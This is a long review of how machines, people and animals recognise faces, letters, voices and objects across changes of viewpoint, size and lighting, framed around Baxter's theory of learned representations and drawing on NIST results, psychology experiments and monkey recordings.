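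Performance does fall as the head turns, and Grother reports that both missed matches and false matches become more common at larger angles. The rise in false matches shows that turned heads become harder to tell apart. If they only looked less like the stored front view, similarity scores would fall for everyone and false matches would become rarer. The representation therefore loses some selectivity as well as some invariance.

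Tiny images cause a similar problem. In one of Grother's examples, a face only 32 by 24 pixels got a high similarity score when compared with a photograph of someone else. A person would say that such a blur could be anyone, but the network still produces an embedding for it, which can by chance lie close to another person's. Grother advises keeping such images out of the system.

The errors that remain in ordinary use come mainly from very poor image quality, long-term ageing, children and injury. A learner can work out the effect of a head turn from other heads, because it follows the laws of geometry, but the effects of ageing, growth and injury are harder to predict. Two people with similar faces at 20 may look quite different at 60, depending on their health, weight and hair, and an injury can change a face in a way that no other face has changed. Children's faces also change quickly,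 and Grother quotes a warning from Apple that its phones are more likely to confuse children under 13.

Identical twins, who make up about 0.7% of Americans, limit how selective a face representation can be. Twins' faces can differ less than two photographs of one person do, so a network that ignores the differences between photographs of one person will tend to ignore the differences between twins.

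Face morphing exploits the same tolerance for small differences. Software blends photographs of two people into one image that resembles both. If an accomplice gets a passport with the blended picture, a border system may accept either person as its owner. A forger can therefore make the kind of hybrid face that Moses and Ullman's proof relies on. A system that accepts small differences must either reject the blend for both people or risk accepting it for both. Comparing the passport picture with a live photograph is more likely to detect the fraud than examining the picture alone.

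### Photographs that vary in their own way

Psychologists who study how people learn faces have objected to the idea of shared transformations. Two photographs of one person can differ because of a haircut, make-up, a habitual smile, weight, age or the camera. Mike Burton, Rob Jenkins and colleagues argue that much of this variation is specific to the person. In their view, learning a face means learning how that face varies, and knowing how other faces vary is only of limited help.

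Burton, Kramer and colleagues (2016) found in *Identity From Variation* that photographs of different people vary in at least partly different ways. They applied principal components analysis to many pictures of the same person. This method finds the direction in which the images differ most, then the next most important direction, and so on. A new photograph of that person is then roughly the average picture plus some amount of each direction. The directions found for one person did not describe photographs of another person well.

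This counts against the strongest reading of Baxter's claim, that any harmless change to one face is also harmless to every other. We can infer less from it about what a learner with many examples could do. The analysis compares one person with another, and a limited set of photographs will reflect accidents, such as how often the person wore a beard. A beard distinguishes a man from a clean-shaven one, but thousands of other men have grown beards. A network trained on thousands of people could learn to ignore a change that only a tenth of them ever show.

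Principal components also describe how a picture changes, but recognition only requires a representation that is insensitive to the change. A representation may be insensitive to two smiles even if they alter different pixels.

The best-known evidence for the objection is a sorting task in *Variability in Photos of the Same Face* (Jenkins, White and colleagues, 2011). The researchers gave people in Britain 40 printed photographs, 20 each of two Dutch celebrities they did not know, and asked them to put all the pictures of the same person into one pile. The typical participant made between seven and eight piles. The number ranged from 3 to 16, so nobody made the correct two. Dutch participants, who knew the two women, did the task almost perfectly.

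The strangers' main mistake was to sort photographs of the same woman into different piles. They seldom put the two women in the same pile. Andrews, Jenkins and colleagues (2015) followed this up in *Telling Faces Together*. Participants who were told how many people the photographs showed sorted them very accurately.

Strangers who sorted the pictures into two correct piles must have seen the photographs of each woman as more like each other than like those of the other woman. In Baxter's terms, their *f* was good enough to separate the two women, but they did not know how much difference to allow within one person, which is a problem with the threshold in *g*. Two people are also much easier to separate than many. The error rate of the program by Duvdevani-Bar and colleagues fell from 31% to 8% when there were fewer candidates. So the task does not show that strangers' *f* would separate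 many people.

Current face recognition systems can match a new person from one stored picture for more than 99% of mugshots, even though they were trained on other people. They could not do this if the way each person's photographs varied were entirely unique to that person, which answers the extreme form of Burton and Jenkins's objection.

This does not rule out a milder version of the claim, that some of the variation is personal. Mugshots and visa photographs are designed to remove the kinds of variation that Burton and Jenkins study, since people face forward with a plain expression. DeepFace was tested on news photographs, which are more like those in the sorting task, and it misjudged one pair in 38, although later networks have done better. Grother lists ageing and injury among the causes of error that remain unsolved, and these are the changes most likely to differ from person to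 person. Some of the variation therefore seems to be personal, but it matters much less for recognition than the sorting task suggests.

A more direct test would take a system that recognizes a person from one photograph and compare adding more photographs of that person with training the network on more photographs of other people. If personal variation is important, adding photographs of the person should remove errors that the extra training cannot.

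### Errors that fall unevenly

Face recognition networks have different error rates for different groups of people, and their false match rates differ the most. So not everything a network learns from some faces carries over equally to all others.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives results for one program that compared good frontal portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and country. With one threshold for everyone, the program wrongly matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, about one in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and about one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, which is more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men.

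NIST also tested searches, in which a program looks for a person in a database of about 350,000 people. When the person was not in the database, one program returned a false match about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for East European women. Part of this gap arose because the database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so a search for an East Asian woman had 3.4 times as many chances to return a false match. Adjusting for this leaves a gap of about 60 times. Another program's false match rate for any group was at most three times its rate for East European women.

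NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives two explanations for the large differences in these rates. It says that false matches arise mainly because the faces are anatomically similar, and that a group's scores can shift upwards if the group was under-represented in the training photographs. These explanations lead to different conclusions about Baxter's claim. If people in some groups looked more alike, even a perfect representation would confuse them more often. If the network had been trained on too few of their faces, it would have learned too little about the features that distinguish them, and the training environment would be at fault.

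The large differences between programs favour the second explanation. NIST ran the programs on the same photographs, so a program that treats the groups almost equally suggests that the pictures contain enough information to do so. However, some search programs adjust each score according to the other faces in the database, which can even out false matches without improving the representation. NIST also says that developers have not trained their programs to equalise false matches, which would be a third reason for the gaps.

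Rates of missed matches differ much less between groups than rates of false matches do, and the differences are often due to poor photography. A camera can underexpose dark skin, and if nobody adjusts it for a very tall person, the head appears tipped. In principle, a network can learn from anyone's photographs to ignore both changes, but they affect some groups more often than others.

On this evidence, the networks' tolerance of changes between photographs of one person carries over to new groups better than their ability to tell people apart. But comparing the two kinds of error somewhat overstates that tolerance. If all the scores for a group shift upwards, the same threshold gives that group more false matches and fewer missed ones, so a low rate of missed matches can be a side effect of the crowding that causes the false matches. A fair test would set a separate threshold for each group,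 so that all had the same rate of false matches, and then compare how many true matches each one lost.

Baxter's theorem does not rule this out, because it limits only the average error, which a small group hardly affects. Nigerian women over 65 are a small part of any photograph collection a developer is likely to gather. The gap is not inherent to faces, however. NIST reports that some developers have addressed the differences since 2019, and it recommends that users set the threshold for the group with the most false matches.

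## Experiments on human observers

Because people learn new words, characters and faces quickly, Baxter infers that they need only a simple *g*. Researchers have tested this ability by presenting people with something new, changing the viewpoint, lighting, position, size or speaker, and checking whether they still recognise it.

### Upright and inverted faces

In *Generalization to Novel Images in Upright and Inverted Faces*, Moses, Ullman and Edelman (1994) photographed 18 men from five angles under four arrangements of lamps, which gave 20 pictures of each man. Participants learned to identify a set of three men from one picture of each, then had to identify them in all 60 pictures. Half of the sets were shown upright throughout and half upside down throughout. The table shows the accuracy of seven participants the first time they saw each set. Guessing would give an accuracy of 33%.

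| Test picture | Upright faces | Inverted faces |
|---|---|---|
| The training picture | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| New viewpoint | 97.0% | 86.5% |
| New lighting | 97.8% | 90.1% |
| New viewpoint and lighting | 97.1% | 85.9% |

The participants recognised the inverted training pictures almost perfectly, but they generalised less well to other pictures of the same men. Under the training lighting, their accuracy on inverted faces fell from 99% at the training angle to 78% at the farthest angle, 51 degrees away.

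Turning two photographs upside down does not change how much they differ, so a process that treats all images alike, such as finding edges, should cope equally well with both orientations. The participants also could not have relied on stored views of each man, because they had seen only one view of him. Moses and colleagues conclude that people use knowledge of how faces in general change, and that the visual system treats upright and inverted faces as different classes. In Baxter's terms, people's *f* suits an environment of upright faces.

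The researchers placed the lamps at face height, so turning a picture upside down did not make the light seem to come from below. But they tested only faces. If people handle every kind of object better when it is upright, the result shows that the invariance depends on orientation, but not that it is specific to faces. Moses and colleagues suggest running the same test on other classes of object.

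Each participant went through every set four times, with no feedback on the test pictures. By the fourth time, accuracy on new viewpoints of inverted faces had risen to 95.0%. The difficulty returned when participants saw a new set of inverted men, so they had learned about the particular men they had seen and not about inverted faces in general. But each participant saw only nine inverted faces, and Baxter's theory gives no reason to expect them to learn a new *f* from so few tasks.

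### Faces that are harder to recognise

Choosing among three faces is also much easier than recognising people in everyday life. If each wrong face had an independent 1.5% chance of seeming a better match than the right one, a person choosing among three faces would make a mistake 3% of the time, about as often as in the experiment. With a hundred faces, the same person would make a mistake 78% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because real confusions are not independent: a poor photograph can resemble many people. But a score of 97% with three faces is weak evidence of how well people would do with a hundred.

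O'Toole, Edelman and Bülthoff (1998), in *Stimulus-specific effects in face recognition over changes in viewpoint*, tested people with pictures of 72 heads, made from laser scans with most of the hair removed. Each of 90 participants studied 36 faces from the front, in three-quarter view or in profile, and then judged whether each of the 72 faces was old or new. Recognition depended on both the studied view and the test view. When the view changed, people were more reluctant to call a face old.

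The researchers also scored each face separately. People did not necessarily recognise a face well in profile if they recognised it well from the front. Even when the view stayed the same between study and test, scores for one view explained at most 17% of the variation in scores for another. Each face appeared only ten times in each condition, so some of this mismatch must be due to chance.

O'Toole and colleagues compared people with a program that estimates how a face would look from another angle, using a rule learned from 18 other faces, and then compares the estimate with stored faces. The rule, which describes how faces in general change with angle, works best for typical faces, but these are also the easiest to confuse with each other. An unusual face may produce a bad estimate that still does not resemble any other face. People also found it harder to recognise faces that other participants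 had rated as typical.

*The structure of face–space is tolerant to lighting and viewpoint transformations* (Blank and Yovel, 2011) suggests that the relations between faces may stay the same when the lighting changes. Two pictures of Jim in different light may look less alike than pictures of Jim and Dan in the same light. But if Jim looks more like Dan than like Joe in one light, the same may be true in the other. Blank and Yovel asked 24 people to rate the similarity of every pair of 36 faces. Half the people saw the faces lit from the front and half saw them lit from above, so each face had a list of its similarities to the other 35 in each light. Two lists for the same face agreed better than two lists for different faces in 94% of comparisons.

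The similarities also largely held in a second experiment, in which faces turned by 60 degrees. The program by Duvdevani-Bar and colleagues, which describes a new face by its resemblance to ten others, relies on the same regularity. If people also describe faces this way, their *f* could place the front and side views of a face far apart, but they would need to have seen other faces from both angles, as most adults have. The ratings show that this information is available, but not that people use it to recognise faces.

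### Unfamiliar letters

In *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision*, Han, Roig and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could recognize unfamiliar Korean letters after changes in size and position. A letter appeared for 33 milliseconds, too briefly for participants to move their eyes to it. About two seconds later, they saw either the same letter or a different one and had to say whether it was the same, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

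Ten people were right more than 83% of the time even when the letter became ten times larger or smaller between the two flashes. Their accuracy was not significantly different when the size stayed the same, although a test of ten people could have missed a small difference. This is good evidence that tolerance to size extends to new characters.

Tolerance to position was more limited and depended on the size of the letter. People still did well when letters two degrees high were shifted seven degrees from the centre of gaze. With letters half a degree high, about the width of the full moon, accuracy fell significantly after a shift of one degree. The eye sees less detail away from the centre, which explains part of this limit. But three Korean readers were right more than 85% of the time at the farthest positions in the main experiment, so enough detail remained for people who already knew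 the letters to recognize them.

People did worse when they first saw a letter off to one side and then in the centre than when the order was reversed. Outside the laboratory, they can look straight at a new letter. Eye movements therefore do some of the centring that Baxter assigned to a preprocessing stage, and *f* needs less invariance to position. *Idiosyncratic, Retinotopic Bias in Face Identification Modulated by Familiarity* reports that judgements of a face's identity also vary with its position in view, but less so for very familiar faces.

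Han and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits of many sizes and tested them on the Korean letters. An ordinary convolutional network was much less tolerant of changes in size than people were. A network with built-in tolerance to size, which analyses each image at ten scales, came closer to human performance. The researchers conclude that models of human vision should have this tolerance built in, though they allow that people may acquire it in early life. The comparison favours the participants a little, because they had spent years reading letters of every size, while the ordinary network was trained on ten digits.

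### New solid objects

Baxter's own example was rotation, and people do not automatically recognize shapes equally quickly in every orientation. Tarr and Vuong, in *Visual Object Recognition*, describe a 1989 experiment in which Michael Tarr and Steven Pinker taught people names for new flat shapes. With practice, the participants became equally fast at naming the shapes in every orientation they had trained on. In new orientations, they took longer the farther a shape was rotated from the nearest familiar orientation.

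Tarr and Pinker explained this by mental rotation, which resembles Baxter's letter-straightening machine except that larger corrections take longer. The machine would have one standard position for each shape, but these participants seemed to turn a shape to the nearest position they had practised. Their straightening relied partly on memories of the particular shape.

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people store particular views of solid objects or describe the objects by features that survive a change of view. Irving Biederman defends the second position. He and others use the term nonaccidental properties for features that usually stay the same as an object turns, such as whether an edge is straight or curved, or whether two edges are parallel. Metric properties, such as the relative length of a part or the angle between two parts, appear to change with the viewing direction.

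Biederman and Bar (1999), in *One-shot viewpoint invariance in matching novel objects*, compared metric and nonaccidental properties using simple two-part objects. Participants saw one object for 0.4 seconds and then another for 0.3 seconds, and said whether they were the same. The researchers chose metric and nonaccidental differences that people noticed equally often when the second object was not turned. Turning it by an average of 57 degrees made people more likely to call two different objects the same. These errors rose by 3.3 percentage points for nonaccidental differences and by 46.2 points, to 59.5%, for metric ones.

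This does not contradict Moses and Ullman's theorem. A bent rod looks straight only to a viewer in the plane of the bend. Two almost straight rods can bend in quite different planes, so they look straight from different directions. The theorem may not apply to errors that differ this much between similar objects.

One objection is that the parts of these "new" objects were familiar, a problem that also made the kanji experiment hard to interpret. Biederman and Bar reply that the parts of bent paper clips are familiar too, yet people are bad at recognising new paper clips from new angles. On their account, recognition from new angles depends on whether the objects have distinctive nonaccidental differences.

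*Three-dimensional object recognition is viewpoint dependent*, by Tarr, Williams and colleagues, reports that people responded more slowly to turned objects even when the objects were single, simple parts. Biederman and Bar calculated that the delays corresponded to 750 to 3,600 degrees per second, so a quarter turn added 0.025 to 0.12 seconds. Biederman and Bar (2000) attribute such delays partly to difficulty seeing details and to angles from which a distinguishing feature nearly disappears. Small delays are compatible with either theory, because a fixed *f* could also need more time when the details are hard to see.

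Experiments disagree partly because they use different objects. *Viewpoint Dependence and Object Discriminability* tested one class of new objects in three sets of differing difficulty. Viewpoint did not affect recognition in the easiest set, but affected it equally in the other two. Faces resemble the harder sets because one face differs from another mainly in metric properties. This may be why people need experience with faces in general to recognise a new face from another angle.

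Tarr and Gauthier (1998), in *Do viewpoint-dependent mechanisms generalize across members of a class*, investigated whether learning to cope with new views of some objects helps with others. According to Leibo and colleagues, Tarr and Gauthier found that it did, but only when the objects looked alike. Leibo and colleagues predict that the benefit depends instead on whether the objects change in the same way when they turn, though they admit that this is hard to separate from looking alike.

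### New talkers

Tolerance to a change of voice increases during infancy. In *The role of talker-specific information in word segmentation by infants*, Derek Houston and Peter Jusczyk (2000) played infants words such as "cup" and "dog" spoken by one person, then passages spoken by another. Infants tend to listen longer to a passage that contains a word they recognise. At seven and a half months, infants recognised the words only when the two talkers were of the same sex. At ten and a half months, they also recognised them when the sex differed. The younger infants therefore had some tolerance, but not enough for the larger differences in pitch and formants between men and women.

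Adults can adapt to a foreign accent within minutes. In *Perceptual adaptation to non-native speech* (2008), Ann Bradlow and Tessa Bent trained American listeners on English sentences spoken with a Chinese accent. Listeners who heard several talkers understood a new talker with the same accent better. Listeners who heard only one improved for that talker but not for a new one. Training on several Chinese-accented talkers did not help with a Slovakian accent.

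This fits Baxter's account well. One talker's speech mixes personal habits with the accent, and a listener needs several talkers to work out what they share. But a larger test weakened the evidence. In *Cross-talker generalization in the perception of nonnative speech*, Xin Xie, Linda Liu and Florian Jaeger (2021) ran experiments with 640 people and 20 combinations of training and test talkers. They confirmed the benefit of hearing several talkers but also found some benefit from hearing only one. The size of that second benefit depended on which training talker was paired with which test talker, so the similarity between talkers may matter more than their number.

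Rapid adaptation is also evidence against a fixed *f*. Listeners improve even on sentences they did not hear during training, so they cannot be learning only a new *g* for each word they practised. Something that many words share has changed, and in Baxter's scheme that shared part belongs to *f*. People seem to adjust it to each speaker, much as vocal-tract normalisation estimates a new scaling factor for each speaker.

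### Does quick learning require a simple output function?

Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, tested an arrangement very close to Baxter's. They asked people to learn 64 pairs of new three-dimensional objects, which appeared at random positions, sizes and angles on random backgrounds. After each picture, participants chose between two buttons and found out whether they were right. Average accuracy rose from 65% on the second picture to 87% on the hundredth.

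The researchers then built 2,408 models of this learning. Each took its *f* from a layer of a network trained on photographs, kept it fixed and learned only a linear *g*, using one of seven simple rules. The choice of *f* accounted for 99.8% of the variation in how closely the models matched people, and the choice of learning rule for less than 0.1%. The accuracy of the best 1% of models typically differed from people's by about 8 percentage points, compared with the 5 points expected from random variation in the human data alone.

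A fixed representation and a simple learning rule predicted which objects people found easy and which they found hard, and this is the strongest support for Baxter's account of human learning. Even so, all the models differed from people by more than chance could explain. Every model did worse than people over the first five pictures, the stage that matters most for learning from few examples.

In a second experiment, people learned each object from a single picture, which they saw several times. They recognised it almost perfectly after changes of position, background and contrast, and after rotation within the picture. They did less well after rotation in depth or large changes of size. The best models did worse than people when the object changed size, or when the picture was blurred, noisy or missing some of its pixels. People may have a better *f* than these networks, or they may learn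 *g* better, but the experiment does not show which.

The models also undermine Baxter's inference that *G* must be small. The best one had 2,048 features, so its *G* contained every linear function of 2,048 numbers. In Baxter's formula, the number of examples per task is proportional to the number of features, which would suggest that the model needs thousands. Yet it averaged 88% over the first 100 pictures. Such formulas cover the worst case. If *f* puts pictures of the same object close together and pictures of different objects far apart, many choices of *g* will work, and the learner does not have to find the best one. Quick learning can therefore come from well-separated categories, even with a large *G*.

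Strong expectations can have the same effect as a small *G*. A learner may be able to represent very complicated output functions but start with the ones that suited earlier tasks. The digit program by Miller and colleagues could align an "8" with a "1", but it assigned such a large change a low probability. Lake and colleagues' program learns a character from one example without Baxter's kind of fixed *f*. People who mentally rotate a shape before naming it do extra processing after they see it, which a simple *g* would not do.

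The premise that people learn a face from one example also needs qualifying. Participants in the experiment by Moses and colleagues had at least 105 training trials with three pictures, so they saw each one about 35 times. Meeting someone for a minute provides far more information, because the person moves and talks. A learner with that much data could fit a fairly complicated *g*. People do less well with only a few photographs. *View specific generalisation effects in face recognition* notes that people's ability to recognise familiar faces from any viewpoint does not seem to extend to unfamiliar ones, and in the photograph-sorting task, people often mistook one unfamiliar person for several.

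Surroundings also help recognition. Kallmayer, Võ and Draschkow (2023) explain in *Viewpoint dependence and scene context effects generalize to depth rotated three-dimensional objects* that people find it harder to recognise objects from unusual viewpoints, such as a cup from below, but less so when the scene contains clues. Someone who recognises a new colleague the next day is usually at the office, where there are few candidates. Everyday impressions of how quickly we learn reflect this help, which laboratory tests on plain backgrounds remove.

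All of these alternatives are compatible with the existence of a useful representation. Adults recognise new upright faces, letters and voices after many changes they have never seen or heard applied to them, as Baxter's proposal to look for a representation in biological learners requires. However, adults have decades of experience, so their advantage for upright faces could come from having seen thousands of them, from something present at birth, or from both. Studies of infants narrow the possibilities only a little. *Visual expertise for aerial- and ground-views of houses* cites evidence of some viewpoint invariance at three months, but by then most babies have watched many faces turn. Infants get better at recognising words from new talkers between seven and ten months, which could reflect either learning or brain maturation.

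Moses and colleagues propose an experiment that would address part of this question, in which adults practise for much longer on inverted faces and then try to recognise new ones from a single picture. If they became as good as they are with upright faces, it would show that people can learn a representation for a new class from examples. If they did not, the upright advantage might depend on early experience or on something innate, and experiments on adults could not easily separate the two.

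## Animals raised under control and recordings from the brain

Researchers cannot remove an adult's decades of experience watching faces turn. In animals, they can control what a newborn sees and record from single cells in its brain, which comes closest to what Baxter proposed.

### Chicks that have seen one object

Chicks can walk on the day they hatch and can grow up without a parent. They also imprint, becoming attached to the first conspicuous moving thing they see and trying to stay near it. Justin and Samantha Wood use imprinting to test recognition. Each chick lives in a chamber where the only object is a computer-generated one on a screen. Later the chick chooses between two screens, one showing the familiar object from a new angle and the other an unfamiliar object. A chick that does not recognise its object will spend about half its time near each.

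Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, report that chicks recognised the first object they ever saw when it was shown from new viewpoints, even if they had seen only three pictures of it, 15 degrees apart. The chicks' choices did not simply follow the similarity of the images, whether the images were compared point by point, as in the retina, or by their edges, as in V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

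These chicks had never seen another object, so they could not have learned from other categories how objects change with viewpoint. Baxter's learner gets its *f* from many tasks, but the chick had only one. Evolution may have supplied part of *f*, in which case the many tasks were those of the chick's ancestors. Or chicks may be able to learn a lot from a few views. Because each chick had a single object to learn, the experiment cannot show whether anything carries over from one category to the next. It also requires little selectivity, because the chick only has to choose between two objects.

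Later experiments in the same laboratory varied how the object moved. Chicks raised with a smoothly moving object recognised it from new viewpoints. Chicks whose object changed abruptly from one view to another tolerated new viewpoints less well and were also worse at telling the object from others. Slow movement worked better than fast. A ready-made *f* should not depend on how things moved during the first week of life, so chicks probably learn part of their tolerance from images that follow each other closely. But chicks may also see less of an object that changes abruptly.

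*The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* compares chicks raised with a shaded object and chicks raised with a line drawing of one. The chicks raised with the shaded object recognised it from new viewpoints. Those raised with the drawing performed at chance after more than 100 hours with it, although the walls, floor and heaps of grain in their chambers all had visible surfaces. The paper concludes that newborns need experience with the surfaces of objects to develop object recognition. This does not settle how much of *f* is inborn, since an inborn *f* suited to solid, shaded objects might also fail on line drawings.

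### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, also raised infant monkeys for 6 to 24 months with plenty to look at but no faces, then showed them photographs. Sugita reports that they preferred looking at human and monkey faces and could tell individuals of both species apart. After a month of seeing only one species, they could distinguish faces of that species but had great difficulty with the other.

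The review *Face processing in animal models* takes this as evidence of an innate response to faces. Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) point out in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* that neither the preference for faces nor the ability to tell them apart was statistically significant in the deprived monkeys, though both were in normally raised ones. That weakens the case for an innate ability, but a non-significant result from a few animals does not show that they lacked it.

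Arcaro and colleagues wore welders' masks while they raised three macaques by hand. The monkeys could hear and smell other monkeys, and had toys, soft towels and daily play. They saw no faces except in a small number of pictures during tests. The researchers then scanned their brains and those of four normally raised monkeys.

By 200 days of age, the normally raised monkeys had four or five face patches, small regions that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. These patches appeared in the same places in every scan. After the researchers excluded the parts of the cortex that responded to objects, the pattern of face responses had a correlation of 0.72 between scans. In the face-deprived monkeys, this correlation was 0.02, so any face responses they had were not consistent from scan to scan.

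The face-deprived monkeys did develop regions for hands, bodies and scenes, in roughly the usual places. Their hand regions were larger than normal, averaging 311 cubic millimetres compared with 202. In photographs, they looked at hands more than faces, whereas the other monkeys looked more at faces, even before their face patches had formed. Arcaro and colleagues propose that monkeys learn what is worth looking at, and that where images of those things usually fall on the retina determines where the specialised regions develop.

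Arcaro and colleagues answer the objection that the monkeys were born with face regions and lost them through lack of use by pointing out that nobody has found such regions at birth. They also argue that an innate region that needs experience to survive is hard to distinguish from a learned one. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review from the same laboratory, reports that the face regions never reached normal strength even after the monkeys began to see faces. Early experience therefore seems to matter more than later experience, and this could also limit how much adults gain from practising on inverted faces.

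Seeing hands, bodies and scenes did not give the monkeys a normal system for faces. This agrees with the simulations by Leibo and colleagues, in which stored views of other objects did not help recognise turned heads. But the scans measured only which regions responded most to faces, not whether the monkeys could recognise a new face after the head turned. An *f* learned from other things might allow that without a specialised region.

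A network experiment makes this a real possibility. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* removed every picture containing a face from a network's training set. The network could still sort faces from other objects and tell individual faces apart, and some of its units responded mainly to faces, though they were less specialised than those in an ordinary network. Unlike a monkey, the network learned from an enormous range of labelled photographs.

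### Cells that respond to a face from any angle

The best evidence that a brain contains an invariant representation of faces comes from Freiwald and Tsao's *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System*. They recorded from cells in four of the six face patches of two monkeys while showing them pictures of 25 people, each from eight directions, including from behind. The table shows how the patches differed.

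| Face patch | Average delay before cells responded | Cells affected by whose face it was | Effect of turning the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two middle patches | 88 milliseconds | 19% | Cells respond to particular views |
| Anterior lateral patch | 104 milliseconds | 45% | Cells respond alike to mirror-image views |
| Anterior medial patch | 124 milliseconds | 73% | Responses change little, except for the back of the head |

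In the anterior lateral patch, 92 of 215 cells responded at least twice as strongly to a profile as to a frontal view. On average, those cells responded 92% as strongly to the opposite profile as to the one they responded to most. In the anterior medial patch, the activity pattern for a person in left profile was more like the pattern for the same person looking up than the pattern for someone else in left profile. These cells as a group therefore reacted more to a change of person than to a large turn of the head, which is what Baxter means by a representation.

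The monkeys had never met these people. Freiwald and Tsao conclude that the animals' earlier learning produced a representation that extends to new faces. But the monkeys saw the same 200 pictures repeatedly during the recordings, so they may have become familiar with them. Some distinguishing details, such as skin tone, may also be visible from many angles. Because the monkeys were already familiar with faces, the recordings show that the representation exists but not where it came from. They also test only faces, so they leave open whether the same cells would tolerate rotation of other objects.

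Freiwald and Tsao suggest that cells in the anterior lateral patch combine signals from cells that respond to mirror-image views, and that cells in the anterior medial patch then combine all the views. The cells' response delays fit this order. The scheme resembles the pooling over stored views in the theory of Anselmi and colleagues. The first step uses the left-right symmetry of faces, which Moses and Ullman found makes some invariance to viewpoint possible.

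The mirror-image step may not depend on faces. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* reports the same behaviour in networks trained to recognise objects, even when the training set contained no faces, and attributes it to training on many kinds of symmetrical object. This part of the tolerance could therefore extend well beyond one class of object. Evidence for a similar step in people is weaker. According to *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses*, one study found it in a human face area, but other researchers think simple similarities between the images could explain such findings.

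### Wire objects and everyday objects

In *Shape representation in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys*, Logothetis, Pauls and Poggio found much less invariance to viewpoint when monkeys learned objects unlike any they had seen before. They trained two monkeys to recognise computer-generated objects that looked like bent wire or lumpy blobs, and recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, which also contains the face patches.

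Of 970 cells, 61 responded to one or two views of a familiar object. Their responses faded as the object turned, typically over about 30 degrees in either direction. Only three cells responded to a particular object from every angle. Yet the monkeys recognised these objects from all sides, after practising on several views of each or receiving feedback on every view. Different cells responded to different views of the same object, so the monkeys could have recognised it by treating any of those views as a match. In Baxter's terms, most of the tolerance to rotation would then be in *g*, which has to learn each object from several views.

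Monkeys still needed several views of a wire object after practising on many of them. One monkey completed 682,000 trials with 125 wire objects. When a monkey had learned a wire object from one view, it recognised the object less well the farther the object was rotated in depth, and up to 15 more sessions made little difference. Baxter's theory would predict this if wire objects share no useful rule for how they turn, and Leibo and colleagues found that bent wires changed in less similar ways than any other objects they measured.

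The monkeys learned to tolerate rotation within the picture, the change in Baxter's example, much more easily than turns in depth. At first they often failed to recognise an object when its image was rotated far enough, so they did not start with an *f* that was fully invariant to rotation. Over a few sessions, without being told whether they were right, they came to recognise some objects at nearly every angle. Changes in size caused even less difficulty. The researchers systematically tested nine view-selective cells. All nine tolerated changes in size, and three also tolerated changes in position.

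Ordinary objects lie somewhere between faces and wires. Ratan Murty and Arun (2015), in *Dynamics of 3D view invariance in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, showed monkeys 45 animals and everyday objects they had never been trained on, each from two angles 45 degrees apart. Of the 111 cells recorded, 84 had significantly correlated responses to the two angles, so an object that strongly excited a cell from one angle tended to do so from the other. They suggest that earlier results disagreed because the image of a wire changes drastically with viewpoint, while the images of most natural objects change less.

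Early in each response, the cells were sensitive mainly to the view, and only later to the object's identity. The invariance appeared even for silhouettes, so much of it may come from outlines that stay similar as an object turns. Matching the two views by stretching and slanting the image explained part of the later invariance. If the brain does something like this, it uses a transformation that many objects approximately share, and the delay would help explain why people are much worse at recognising turned objects after a glimpse.

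### Learning from what comes next

Anselmi and colleagues suggested that a brain could use the fact that successive images usually show the same object. A single cell could do so by learning to respond similarly to successive images.

One way to express the idea is to let *z*ₜ be a cell's response at time *t* and to adjust the cell's connections so that

the average of (*z*ₜ₊₁ − *z*ₜ)²

is as small as possible. Suppose there are only four images: a small "A", a large "A", a small "B" and a large "B". Nine times out of ten, the next image shows the same letter at the other size. One time in ten, it shows the other letter at the same size. A cell that responds with 0 to small letters and 1 to large ones has an average squared change of 0.9. A cell that responds with 0 to any "A" and 1 to any "B" has an average of 0.1, so the rule favours the cell that ignores size.

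A cell that always gives the same response has an average of 0, so the rule needs a second part that keeps responses to different images spread out. *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* describes a rule with both parts and uses it to reproduce an experiment in which Nuo Li and James DiCarlo switched objects while a monkey's eyes were moving.

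Li and DiCarlo reasoned that if monkeys learn this way, false sequences should damage their tolerance. In the earlier experiment, one object became another whenever the monkey looked towards a certain position, and cells gradually confused the two objects at that position. Li and DiCarlo (2010), in *Unsupervised Natural Visual Experience Rapidly Reshapes Size-Invariant Object Representation*, did the same with size, and without relying on eye movements:

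1. For each recording site in the inferior temporal cortex, they chose an object P that produced a strong response and an object N that produced a weaker one.
2. They measured the difference between the two responses at three sizes.
3. While the monkey looked at one of the objects at medium size, they changed its size after a tenth of a second. At one size, P always became N and N became P. At the other, the object stayed the same.
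4. After 800 to 1,600 such false changes, over two to three hours, they measured the responses again.

At the size with the false changes, the difference between the responses to P and N, initially about 20 spikes (electrical pulses) per second on average, shrank by about 9 spikes per second for every 800 false changes. At the normal size, where objects kept their identity, there was no significant change. The effect also appeared when objects grew or shrank smoothly while changing shape, as they might in a natural scene. Some sites that had barely distinguished the objects at the false size ended up responding more to N than to P. Others that had distinguished them poorly at the normal size improved there, so natural sequences can build tolerance as well as maintain it.

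The researchers also tested a second pair of objects, which the monkeys never saw during the false changes. Responses to these objects did not change on average, so the relearning was specific to the objects in the sequences, or at least to their visual features. If these cells depended on a single rule for how everything changes with size, and the false sequences had altered that rule, responses to the second pair should have changed too.

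This counts only weakly against the idea that the adult brain stores tolerance to size as one shared rule. Turning P into N does not determine what a third object should turn into, so it is not a transformation that could apply to every object. After years of normal experience, a monkey also has little reason to expect other objects to behave as strangely as these two. A better test would show some objects undergoing an unfamiliar but consistent change, such as a particular distortion, and check whether tolerance to it extends to other objects.

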